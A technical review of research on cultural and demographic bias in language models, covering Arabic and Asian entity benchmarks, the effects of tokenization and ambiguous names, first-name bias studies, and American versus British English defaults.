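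The team tested 16 models trained on Arabic. In sentences that called for an Arab entity, the models gave a Western one a higher probability in roughly 40% to 65% of comparisons, about as often as in the neutral sentences. Models trained only on Arabic did this too, though usually less often than multilingual ones. Putting a few Arab entities in the prompt as examples reduced this tendency in most models, but adding the label "Arab" made little difference.

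When marking the places mentioned in a text, the models also scored up to 20 points lower on Arab places than on Western ones. They more often misclassified a sentence as negative when it contained an Arab entity. In the stories they wrote, they used "poor" more often for characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more often for those with Western names. This difference more likely reflects associations in the training text than ambiguity in the names.

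Naous, Ryan and colleagues tested how much preference for Western entities the text alone could produce by training simple statistical models, which count sequences of up to four words, on six Arabic collections. Arabic Wikipedia produced the strongest preference, followed by international news and a web crawl. Local news and tweets produced the weakest. Much of Arabic Wikipedia is about Western subjects, and many Arabic web pages may be machine translations from English. The counting method was the same for all six collections, so the differences in preference come from the data.

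### CAMeL-2 and its two languages

For CAMeL-2, Naous and Xu nearly tripled the number of entities to 58,086 and added an English version of each. They dropped garments and kept the other types. The 367 contexts, all in both languages, consist of the 250 sentences that suit only Arab entities and 117 longer posts that refer to the entity less directly. In one post, a sheikh receives a delegation from a place and promises to solve their problems. Naous and Xu took the English form of 88% of the entities from Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. They looked up the usual spelling of the rest, such as "Mdhilla" instead of "Mzilla" for a Tunisian football club.

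The Arab and Western lists are not equally difficult. The researchers took 23,765 Arab places, including villages, suburbs and neighbourhoods, from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The Western places come from Wikidata's list of cities. The researchers also discarded OpenStreetMap names of more than one word, because most of them contained recurring terms such as "hill" or "valley". The word "valley" at the start of a name marks it as a place, whereas a one-word name is more likely to look like an ordinary word. The selection may therefore have made the Arab places harder to recognize than a typical sample.

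### The Cultural Bias Score

CAMeL and CAMeL-2 measure a model's preferences with the Cultural Bias Score (CBS). For one Arab entity *a*, it is the share of comparisons in which a Western entity gets the higher probability in the same context:

CBS(*a*) = (1 / *KM*) Σₖ Σⱼ **1**[ *P*(*b*ⱼ | *c*ₖ) > *P*(*a* | *c*ₖ) ],

where *c*₁ to *c*_K are the contexts and *b*₁ to *b*_M the Western entities. The term **1**[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in two sentences about an Arab grandmother's cooking, and its probabilities for majboos, a rice dish from the Gulf, and three Western dishes are as follows.

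| Context | majboos | lasagna | pizza | goulash | Western dishes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2 of 3 |

Western dishes are ahead in three of the six comparisons, so the score for majboos is 50%. The size of each lead doesn't affect the score, so lasagna would count the same at 0.0041 as at 0.4.

Only Arab entities suit these contexts, so an ideal model would score close to 0%. A model that ignored culture would score about 50% on average. The scores of 40% to 65% in CAMeL therefore suggest that the models barely used the cultural clues in the sentence, and are weaker evidence that they favored the West. With CAMeL-2, Naous and Xu found lower scores in English than in Arabic for nearly every model and type of entity. The English scores for personal names and places fell to between 15% and 30%. Food and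 drink were the exception, with high scores in both languages.

### How large the gaps are

The other main test asks a model to copy an entity out of a text. Naous and Xu put an entity into the gap of one of the longer posts and asked the model, for example, to extract the food dish. The percentages of correct answers for Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters from Meta, were:

| Entity type | Arabic: Arab | Arabic: Western | Gap | English: Arab | English: Western | Gap |
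|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.66 | 95.59 | 14.93 | 98.58 | 99.89 | 1.31 |
| Women's names | 63.38 | 77.39 | 14.01 | 99.86 | 99.14 | −0.72 |
| Football clubs | 68.58 | 79.01 | 10.43 | 92.77 | 96.02 | 3.25 |
| Men's names | 75.45 | 76.23 | 0.78 | 99.43 | 99.78 | 0.35 |
| Dishes | 84.08 | 84.71 | 0.63 | 95.84 | 98.21 | 2.37 |
| Places of worship | 82.49 | 82.98 | 0.49 | 98.52 | 97.69 | −0.83 |
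| Authors | 92.62 | 90.28 | −2.34 | 98.99 | 99.16 | 0.17 |
| Drinks | 82.65 | 78.19 | −4.46 | 99.14 | 97.71 | −1.43 |

In Arabic, the model did much better on Western entities in three of the eight categories, about equally well on both in three others, and better on Arab entities in the remaining two, authors and drinks. An explanation based on particular names fits this pattern better, since some kinds of entity are more likely than others to have ambiguous names. A general preference for Western culture would not produce these differences between categories.

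Averaged across the eight rows, switching from English to Arabic lowered accuracy by about 19 points for Arab entities and 15 for Western ones, so most of the loss in Arabic doesn't depend on the entity's culture. English accuracy was so close to 100% that there was little room for a gap between Arab and Western entities, and a harder test might have revealed one.

Other models had a similar gap for places but differed on other categories. Aya-23, a multilingual model with 35 billion parameters, was 10.5 points better on Western places and 12.8 points better on Western drinks, but about three points better on Arab dishes. AceGPT-v2, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Arabic, still had an 11-point gap for places but did better on Arab dishes than Western ones.

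The gaps were widest in smaller models that the researchers had trained further to mark entities in text. In Arabic, the multilingual model XLM-R had an F1 score of 64.07 on Arab places and 91.32 on Western ones, compared with 89.54 and 95.71 in English. F1 combines the share of real entities that the model marked with the share of its marks that were right. Comparing the two languages is less reliable here because the extra training used different annotated texts for each, with four times as many examples of food and drink in English as in Arabic.

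### Frequent words that are also names

Naous and Xu counted how often each entity appears in the Arabic and English parts of the web corpus mC4 and compared the counts with models' accuracy. Models did best on entities that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse on the rarest names and dishes, as expected if models need many examples to learn a word. But accuracy in Arabic also fell steeply for entities with more than a million occurrences, while the drop in English was much smaller.

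Many of the most frequent Arab entities are polysemous words, which have several meanings. *Djedida* is a village and also means "new", al-Hamra is a place and also means "red", and *matruha* can be a place name or mean "proposed". *Djedida* may occur millions of times, but only a tiny fraction of those occurrences refer to the village.

To measure how much more common this is in Arabic, the researchers took the 100 most frequent names, dishes and places in each language and recorded the part of speech of each in 1,000 sentences. They summarized the results by entropy,

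*H* = −Σ *p*(tag) log₂ *p*(tag),

which is 0 bits if a word is always a noun and rises as its uses become more varied. A word that is a noun 90% of the time and an adjective 10% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The Arabic names averaged 0.799 bits and the English ones 0.104. Part of the difference comes from capital letters, which distinguish "Mark" from "mark" in English and which Arabic doesn't have. Without capitals, the English figure rose to 0.267 bits, still only a third of the Arabic one.

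The researchers also used place names to test ambiguity within Arabic. Some Arab places are named with ordinary Arabic words. Others, such as Beirut, whose name comes from Phoenician, have names from older or neighbouring languages that mean nothing else in Arabic. The researchers took the 100 most frequent places in each Arab country and looked up their names in a dictionary. Most models extracted close to 90% of the places whose names had one meaning, but even models with about 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% on the ambiguous ones.

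Accuracy also varied among Arab countries with the ambiguity of their place names. Llama-3.3-70B did best on the Comoros, where place names come from Comorian, and its accuracy was 40% to 60% for countries with many ambiguous place names. It was near 90% for every Western country. In English, the difficulty with ambiguous Arab names largely disappeared. Larger models did better on both kinds of name, so the more capable models of 2026 may have a smaller gap.

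Names from any culture can be ambiguous. "Ben" in Arabic letters looks the same as the words for "son of" and "coffee", and "Yvonne" can look like "iPhone". In English, an Arab woman's name can be spelled "Asia", like the continent. Naous and Xu describe the result in Arabic as a "perceived" Western bias, because the models have trouble with ambiguous words and most of those are Arab. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) objects that they never concretely define cultural bias. The definition affects the remedy. If bias means a preference for Western culture, a model that mistakes a village's name for an adjective may not be biased, but Arab users still get worse results.

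An Arabic name can also be a word in Persian, Urdu, Pashto or Kurdish, which use forms of the Arabic script, and multilingual models learn from text in all of these languages. The researchers give the example of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane, whose name matches a Persian word for "weight". Accuracy was lower on Arab places and dishes whose names were more frequent in these other languages. It held up better for personal names, perhaps because speakers of Persian or Urdu use many of the same first names. Persian and Urdu have also borrowed many words from Arabic, so a string that is common in them is often an ordinary word in Arabic too. The trend may therefore partly reflect ambiguity within Arabic rather than a separate effect of the other languages.

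Scarce training data could still be a cause. A village called "New" may be mentioned as rarely as an obscure village with an unambiguous name, and the string "New" nearly always means something else. To separate the effects of scarcity and ambiguity, researchers would need to count how often each name refers to the village, then compare ambiguous and unambiguous names with equal counts.

### What the tokenizer adds

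BPE tends to keep common words whole, so both meanings of *djedida* share one embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token before the model processes its context. The model learns this embedding mostly from sentences in which the word means "new". When the word refers to a village, later stages of the model have to use the rest of the sentence to identify that meaning.

Naous and Xu therefore grouped Arab places by the number of tokens their names take up in Llama-3.3-70B, in the Arabic-English model JAIS-13B and in ARBERT, a small model trained only on Arabic. Accuracy was lowest for single-token names, especially if the token is an ambiguous word, and rose with the number of tokens. Across a larger set of models, those with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did best on single-token names, and those with very large ones did much worse. ARBERT, with 93,000 Arabic tokens, had the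 most obvious problem. Naous and Xu conclude that frequency-based tokenization leads to the difficulty and that large Arabic vocabularies make it worse. Other researchers have begun to repeat this as an established finding, for example in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026).

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. A tokenizer splits a string the same way whatever it means. If *maqluba* took two tokens, the adjective would take the same two, and the model would still have to use context to tell the dish from the adjective. Splitting could plausibly help indirectly. The pieces would also belong to other words, so their embeddings would be less closely tied to "flipped", and the model might rely more on context. However, the comparison by number of tokens doesn't test this explanation.

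Arab names that are a single token tend to be frequent, and frequent names are often ambiguous. Names that take three or four tokens are mostly rare strings, which are seldom ordinary words. Accuracy would therefore rise with the number of tokens even if tokenization had no effect of its own. The dictionary check reduces this problem but does not remove it, because it measures ambiguity differently for single-token and longer names. In a single-token name, the ambiguous word is the entire name, whereas for longer names the researchers checked whether one of the tokens matches such a word, which is a much milder kind of ambiguity.

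The comparison by vocabulary size has other weaknesses. The models differ in size, training text, languages and design, and any of these could explain why some did worse. Each model also has its own set of single-token names, so the test differed from model to model. The counts come from mC4, and a string that is frequent there may be less common in a particular model's training text.

Two experiments in other settings controlled which tokens languages share. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 small models, each on English and one other language. They always cut the text in the same places but changed which tokens the two languages had in common. They then trained each model on English examples of a task and tested it in the other language. For English and Arabic, the task of judging how two sentences relate gave these results, where guessing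 would be right a third of the time:

| Tokens that English and Arabic share | Accuracy in Arabic |
|---|---|
| All that normally overlap | 61.3% |
| Only those with the most similar meanings | 61.1% |
| Only those with the least similar meanings | 49.4% |
| None | 32.9% |

Kallini and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations. The English-Arabic model that shared only tokens with dissimilar meanings represented the two uses of a shared token more similarly than the two uses of a token that had similar meanings but was not shared. This supports the first half of the explanation for Arabic, that sharing a token makes a model represent different meanings more similarly. It gives less support to the second half, that this worsens performance, because sharing even these tokens worked better than sharing none. However, the test measured how well a skill carries over from English,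 which is a different task from recognizing an ambiguous village name.

In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) addressed ambiguous words more directly. They trained small Dutch-English models and tested false friends, words with the same spelling but different meanings in the two languages, such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. The Dutch and English words shared one embedding in some models and had separate embeddings in others. Every test word was a single token in all the models, because earlier work had found that splitting a word can affect its probability. False friends with a shared embedding were easier to predict than comparable Dutch words, although they should have been harder if sharing caused confusion. The effect came mainly from frequency, since a shared embedding learns from text in both languages.

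This result suggests that two meanings in one token don't always do harm. But predicting a word only requires getting the letters right, whatever they mean, while extraction requires the model to identify "new" as a village. The models also learned from three times as much Dutch as English, and Škrjanec and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned the English meanings well enough for them to interfere.

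An experiment with Arabic names could separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of ambiguity in the text. Researchers would choose names that are single tokens, half ambiguous and half with one meaning, and match the halves for frequency. They would then train two models on the same text with the same settings. One tokenizer would keep the names whole. The other would lack the merges that complete them, with other entries added to keep the vocabulary the same size. If splitting improved accuracy on the ambiguous names and left the others unchanged, the tokenizer would be a cause in its own right. If splitting made no difference to either group, the problem would lie in the ambiguity of the text. A third model could use separate tokens for the dish and the adjective, as Škrjanec and colleagues did for the two languages, to show the most that a better tokenizer could achieve.

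*DeformAr* (2025), which studies how models recognize entities in Arabic and English, found no earlier research that examined tokenization and the quality of pretraining data together. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports on billion-parameter models whose tokenizers were trained on different mixtures of Arabic text. The models scored 26% or 27% on one test of Arab culture and between 72% and 75% on another, and no tokenizer was best on both. These differences are too small to show much, and the tests measure general cultural knowledge and do not assess ambiguous names separately.

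### Nine Asian languages

If ambiguity and single tokens explain the Arabic results, other languages without capital letters might show similar results. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the CAMeL method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Native speakers collected and classified 19,530 entities and 2,173 contexts, each with an English version. The team tested four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters.

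In contexts that suited only an Asian entity, the models still gave a Western one the higher probability far too often, usually in 30% to 40% of comparisons. As with Arabic, the rates were only slightly higher in neutral contexts. These rates are averages, and individual results ranged from about 5% for dishes in Chinese and Urdu to about 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese.

The results for extraction were different. The next table lists accuracy on Asian entities minus accuracy on Western ones, in percentage points, so a positive figure means the model did better on Asian entities.

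| Language | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Aya-Expanse-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Malayalam | 13.2 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 3.5 |
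| Gujarati | 14.4 | 6.0 | 12.9 | 6.5 |

Asian entities did better in 30 of the 36 comparisons, so the Western advantage for places and women's names in Arabic doesn't hold for non-Western languages in general. The ambiguity explanation fits Hindi particularly poorly. Hindi has no capital letters, and many of its first names are ordinary words, such as Asha ("hope") and Kiran ("ray of light"), yet all four models did better on Indian entities. The Camellia team didn't measure ambiguity, so it could still hurt performance on individual Hindi names, with some other factor outweighing it.

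The way the team built the Western list may be part of the reason. They wanted every Western entity in all nine languages, so annotators translated the missing ones. They had to write the names of many Western dishes in Gujarati or Urdu for the benchmark, and some of those spellings may hardly exist on the web. The test also required an exact match, so a model that returned a more common spelling got no credit.

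The exceptions depend on the model. In Urdu, Llama and Qwen did about five points better on Western entities, while Gemma did 21 points better on Pakistani ones. A Pakistani name is equally ambiguous for all three models, so ambiguity alone can't explain the difference. Their tokenizers, training text or later training must contribute, but these all vary together. The Urdu figures are less certain than most because the list of Pakistani entities has only 11 drinks and 17 sports clubs.

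Naous, Savit and colleagues examined the tokenizers of Llama and Qwen. For each language, they calculated the share of tokens in each model's vocabulary that contain at least one character of the language's script. For Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, they counted tokens with its distinctive accented letters. The model with the larger share generally had the lower bias score. Qwen did better in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, while Llama did better in Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Both had almost no tokens for Malayalam or Gujarati.

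This seems to contradict the Arabic study, in which models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse. The two results could both be true if models do better with some tokens for a language but worse with so many that every common word is a single token. No one has tested this across the full range of vocabulary sizes in any one language. A simpler explanation is that vocabulary shares reflect training data, and Camellia treats the vocabularies as a clue to data that the developers don't disclose. The comparison covers only two models, so it can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of training data.

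### Multiplying or averaging token probabilities

A bias score also depends on how researchers combine the probabilities of a name's tokens. CAMeL (Naous, Ryan and colleagues) averages them, while Camellia (Naous, Savit and colleagues) multiplies them. The two methods can rank the same pair of names in opposite orders. Suppose "pizza" is a single token with a probability of 0.010, and "majboos" is two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.008 and the second with a probability of 0.9 given the first. Averaging ranks "majboos" higher, but multiplying gives it 0.0072, which ranks it below "pizza".

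| Rule | pizza | majboos | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.010 | 0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072 | pizza |
| Average | 0.010 | (0.008 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.454 | majboos |

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability that the model would write those tokens, so in that sense it is the correct measure. Splitting a name does not necessarily lower this total, but longer names often have lower totals in practice. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) warns that, for this reason, the shortest answer may often be chosen when answers differ in length. However, *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) found no systematic link between the number of tokens in a sentence and the models' preferences when it used total probabilities. That study compared whole English sentences, in which differences between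 single names matter less.

A string can also be split into tokens in several ways, but the usual calculation of its probability includes only the standard split. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) found in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* that leaving out the others changed the log-probability of a text by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words.

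Averaging distorts the comparison more seriously, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first and so raise the average. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared two-token singular verbs with one-token plural verbs. When it averaged the log probabilities, the singular verbs scored higher at every point after early training, even where the grammar required the plural.

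This could affect the Arabic results. Naous and Xu found the highest bias scores for the most frequent Arab entities, which are also the most likely to be single tokens. If they averaged as in CAMeL, these entities would have been at a disadvantage against Western names of several tokens, whatever the model had learned about either culture. The extraction results are better evidence that ambiguous names cause difficulty, because they depend on the model's answers and not on its probabilities.

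The scoring rule might also explain why the two benchmarks differ on English. Bias scores in CAMeL-2 were lower in English than in Arabic, while those in Camellia were generally higher in English, at 40% to 70%, than in the Asian languages. English tokenizers tend to split Arab and Asian names into more pieces than common Western ones. Averaging would then favor the non-Western names in English, and multiplication would tend to penalize them, which matches the direction of both results. Naous, Savit and colleagues suggest instead that models are trained on too little English text about Asian entities. The benchmarks also cover different cultures and mostly different models, which could also explain the difference.

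Researchers could check this cheaply by scoring the same models with both rules and reporting the number of tokens on each side. They could also use a measure that compares each name with itself:

log *P*(name | context) − log *P*(name | neutral text).

It measures how much the context raises the probability of majboos and, separately, of pizza, which largely cancels out the effects of each name's general rarity and number of tokens. This is a more direct test of whether a model responds to an Arab setting than checking whether majboos is more probable than pizza.

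## First names in American English

American first names suit controlled tests better than Arabic place names. Public records list thousands of them with the sex and the race or ethnicity of the people who have them. Many everyday questions also have the same right answer whether the person is named Nancy or Nichelle, so researchers can swap names and attribute any change in a model's answers to the name. Several early studies did this with models from 2018 and 2019, which are tiny by current standards. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use their method of matching names to separate the tokenizer's effect from the data's.

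### Frequent names are usually whole

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, labelled 3,757 first names by the sex and racial or ethnic group of most people with each name. They counted how often each name appears in the training text of four models, or in public approximations of it, and checked which names each tokenizer keeps as a single token. The table shows their figures for BERT, a Google model from 2018, and for English Wikipedia, which made up most of its training text.

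| Group | Median mentions per name in Wikipedia | Names that are a single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 61.9% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56.3% |
| Asian men | 10,102 | 33.1% |
| Hispanic men | 8,384 | 32.9% |
| White women | 5,968 | 30.8% |
| Asian women | 5,660 | 21.8% |
| Hispanic women | 3,372 | 12.2% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8.1% |

The eight groups are in the same order in both columns. Across individual names, the rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether it was a single token was 0.84 for BERT and between 0.63 and 0.79 for the other three models. White men's names had the highest median frequency in every corpus.

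Wolfe and Caliskan also put each name into the same 1,000 sentences and found that the models' internal representations of rare names changed less from one sentence to the next. They took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had tied rare names too closely to the few contexts where those names appeared in training. But that interpretation relied on a second measurement, which Wolfe (2022) withdrew in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* because of a bug in the code.

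The evidence that rare names have worse associations is also weak. Among names of minority groups, BERT linked the rarer ones more closely with unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness). With a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation disappeared, and GPT-2 showed none with either list.

### Matching names on token count

If a model treats Nichelle differently from Nancy, the reason could be what it has learned about Black and white women, the number of tokens in each name, or both. To separate the two, *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) sorts first names by race or ethnicity, sex and number of BERT tokens (one, two or three). It uses up to 30 names for each of the 24 combinations, 686 in all. Single-token names of Black women can then be compared with single-token names of white women, which holds the token count fixed, or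 with three-token names of Black women, which holds race and sex fixed.

The test questions came from Social IQa, a multiple-choice collection about everyday situations. In one question, Kai makes a wish and truly believes it will come true, and the model has to choose the best description of Kai. The right answer is "a believing person", and it would still be right if the name were Emily or Lakisha. An and Rudinger took 50 questions and used another model to generate many wrong answers by changing words in the right ones, which produced about 4.8 million questions. They then measured which wrong answers BERT chose for each name.

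For each name *n* and word *w*, they calculated a success rate:

SR(*w*, *n*) = (wrong answers containing *w* that the model chose) / (all wrong answers containing *w*),

where both counts come from questions about *n*. For Nichelle, 5,457 wrong answers contained the word "violent", and BERT chose 183 of them over the right answer. The success rate is 183 / 5,457, or 3.35% (the paper prints 3.28%). Each name has a success-rate vector, a list of its rates for 736 words.

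An and Rudinger next tested whether two groups of names have systematically different vectors. They picked three names at random from each group and averaged each group's three vectors. They then assigned every name to the group with the closer average and counted how often the assignment was correct. Suppose the vectors had only two entries, for "violent" and "quiet", and the averages were (3.4, 1.0) for single-token names and (2.0, 2.4) for three-token names. A name with the vector (3.0, 1.4) is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 from the single-token average and √(1.0² + 1.0²) = 1.41 from the three-token average, so the test would label it single-token.

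If the model treated both groups alike, about half the labels would be right, an accuracy of 0.5. An accuracy of 1 means the vectors separate the groups perfectly. To rule out chance, the researchers shuffled the names between the groups 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups were easier to separate than the real ones.

For BERT, almost all accuracies were close to 1. One exception was that the test could not distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. It perfectly separated single-token names of Black women from those of white women, so race mattered even when the token count was the same. Token count also mattered when race and sex were the same.

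The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2. Both use the same BPE tokenizer, which splits many names that BERT keeps whole, such as "Nancy", which becomes "N" and "ancy". An and Rudinger therefore had fewer single-token names, with only eight for Hispanic women and twelve for Black women. The two models also differ from BERT in training text and method, so the tokenizer may not be the reason for the weaker results.

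### Rebalancing the names in fine-tuning data

Before the test, An and Rudinger had fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on the Social IQa task. If the models had learned to treat names differently at this stage, balancing the names in the fine-tuning data should have reduced the differences. They copied the questions and replaced the names with random ones from their groups until all races, both sexes and all token counts were equally common. This technique, called counterfactual data augmentation, made the data 16 times larger, but the groups remained almost as easy to separate.

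The differences therefore probably come mostly from BERT's pretraining, in which some of these names appeared thousands of times more often than others. An and Rudinger left open whether rebalancing the pretraining text would work better. Fine-tuning can still help if it targets consistency directly. An (2025), in *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, reduced stereotypes about gender and occupation by training a model to make the same prediction for slightly different prompts with the same meaning.

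### What matching leaves open

An and Rudinger counted how often 608 of their names appeared in Wikipedia and a collection of books. Single-token names were more frequent on average than longer ones, though names with the same token count can differ greatly in frequency. Comparing single-token and three-token names of Black women therefore also compares common names with rare ones, so frequency could explain some or all of the effect that An and Rudinger attribute to token count. Names of two and three tokens had similar frequencies, so comparing those two groups is a better test of the tokenizer's effect.

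Frequency may also contribute to the apparent effect of race, since a white man's single-token name may well be more common in the training text than a Black woman's. Name length also differs. Asian names in the sample averaged 4.4 letters, compared with 6.5 for Black names, and short names are more likely to be a single token. Some names also call a famous person to mind. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord found in *You are grounded!* that models continued sentences about someone named Donald very differently from sentences about people with other names, because they associated the name with Donald Trump.

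The clustering test also measures only whether the model treats names differently, not whether it treats some worse. The vectors would separate two groups perfectly if the model made more mistakes with one of them, but also if it made equally many mistakes involving different words. With 736 entries per name, even very small differences can separate the groups if they are consistent. The test therefore can't show whether single-token names have an advantage. In Arabic, as the CAMeL-2 results showed, single-token place names did worst.

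*Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models* (Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu, 2023) measured accuracy on Social IQa for the 200 most common names in US birth records and 200 of the rarest. After fine-tuning, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 were about equally accurate with both groups. Their answers were slightly less consistent for rare names, with the share of name pairs that received the same answer 1% to 2% lower. So the names affected which answers the models gave but had no clear effect on accuracy. The study varies name frequency without controlling for token count, which is the opposite weakness to An and Rudinger's.

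### Matched names in current models

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) examines how the tokenizers of 12 current models split nearly half a million first names, mostly from Florida voter records. Only 4,052 names are a single token in all 12. Among common names with a clear link to one group, 64.8% of white men's names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. The gap that Wolfe and Caliskan found in BERT has persisted in tokenizers with much larger vocabularies.

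Even among names of the same length and with the same number of voters, the odds that a Black-associated name is a single token are 0.42 times those of a white-associated name. If the chance were 50% for the white-associated name, it would be about 30% for the Black-associated one. The odds for men's names are 3.36 times those for women's. A tokenizer has no information about race or sex, so these gaps probably reflect how often the names appear in text. Writers may mention men more often than their share of voters would suggest, and many men's names are also surnames.

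Nayeem and Rafiei then formed 200 pairs of names, each with one name that is a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral tokenizers and another that takes two or three tokens in all of them. The names in a pair belong to the same race and sex category and are similar in length and number of voters. The researchers gave three models identical descriptions of, for example, a fellowship applicant, followed by "In one adjective, [name] seems". They scored the model's probabilities for the next word by

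*S* = Σ *P*(*a*) *w*(*a*),

where *P*(*a*) is the probability of adjective *a* and *w*(*a*) its weight. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. In the clinical task, a higher score means more concern about the patient, so "worried" has a positive weight.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers calculated the score at an intermediate layer and at the output. The table shows the average score of single-token names minus that of split names, for 100 pairs that they did not use to design the test.

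| Task | Intermediate layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | −0.027 |
| Hiring: competence | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Clinical assessment: concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 |

Inside the models, single-token names scored higher on all four tasks. At the output, which determines what a user sees, they scored higher only for lending. They scored lower for hiring and clinical concern, and the fellowship difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The averages from inside the models also depend heavily on Qwen3-4B, where the fellowship gap was 0.366, compared with 0.026 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.001 in Ministral-3B.

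In a further experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei pushed the models' internal representations of the names towards or away from concepts such as competence, and this changed which of two candidates the models later chose. This shows that the models use such information, but not that splitting a name changes a decision, because the tokens stayed the same.

Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they don't know how often each name appeared in the models' training data. They matched names by voter count, which is a poor substitute. If two names have equally many voters but three separate tokenizers all keep the same one whole and split the other, the whole one is very likely more common in text. The pairs therefore probably still differ in frequency, the main factor the matching was meant to remove. Their larger comparison included OLMo-3-7B, whose training text is public, so names could be matched by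 actual mentions for at least one current model.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) found no visible effect of token count on which first names models chose. The researchers asked five small open-weight models which of two names best fitted sentences such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025". The models tended to choose women's names, more popular names, and names typical of people born in the 1980s rather than the 2010s. The tendency to choose white-associated names was weaker, and two of the models didn't show it. Names chosen often had about the same average token count as names chosen rarely. But all the names came from lists of the 500 most popular for their decade and sex, which leave out the rare names most likely to take many tokens. The researchers also judged the effect of token count from a graph and left it out of their statistical model.

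Tests of simulated decisions suggest that the direction of name bias has changed since the early studies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of résumés with names typical of Black and white applicants. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no gap or favored Black applicants by up to 3 percentage points. For *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues had four models score job candidates. In the four comparisons with a statistically significant difference, white men's names scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. They warn that names also signal social class and that five names per group are too few to separate group effects from the effects of individual names.

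*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the names did. White men's names are still the most likely to be a single token. If that gives them any advantage in these decisions, other influences, such as training after pretraining, are now strong enough to cancel or reverse it.

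## American and British English from training data to output

American and British English offer more closely matched pairs than first names do, because "color" and "colour" can replace each other in any sentence without changing its meaning. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) traces this difference through the training data, the tokenizer, and the model's probabilities and output. American forms had an advantage at almost every stage.

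### Word pairs and phrase frequencies

The study uses 1,813 word pairs, each with an American and a British form. In 1,538 pairs, the forms are two spellings of the same word, such as "traveler" and "traveller". The other 275 are different words for the same thing, such as "elevator" and "lift". The American share for a pair is the American form's count in a corpus divided by the combined count of both forms.

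Nayeem and Rafiei counted the words without considering context, and some of the words are used in both countries. British writers use "program" for software, and some British publishers prefer "organize". Americans usually write "aesthetic" and "dialogue", which the list treats as British, and advice to lift weights adds to the count for "lift". These errors go in both directions, so they make individual figures less exact but probably don't cause the overall pattern.

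The list also misses differences in grammar and phrasing, such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". To include these, the researchers built a scoring method called DIALIGN, which compares a text's phrases with American and British books. It takes every sequence of two to five words and discards those that contain a person, organization or place, or consist only of very common words such as "of the". It then looks up how frequent each remaining phrase was between 1950 and 2022 in the American and British collections of Google Books. If these frequencies are *f*_A and *f*_B, the phrase contributes

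|log₂(*f*_A / *f*_B)| × |*f*_A − *f*_B| / (*f*_A + *f*_B)

to the total for the country where it is more frequent. Phrases that contain a word from the list of pairs get 1.5 times this weight. The American score is the American total divided by the sum of both totals, and a text with a score above 0.5 counts as American.

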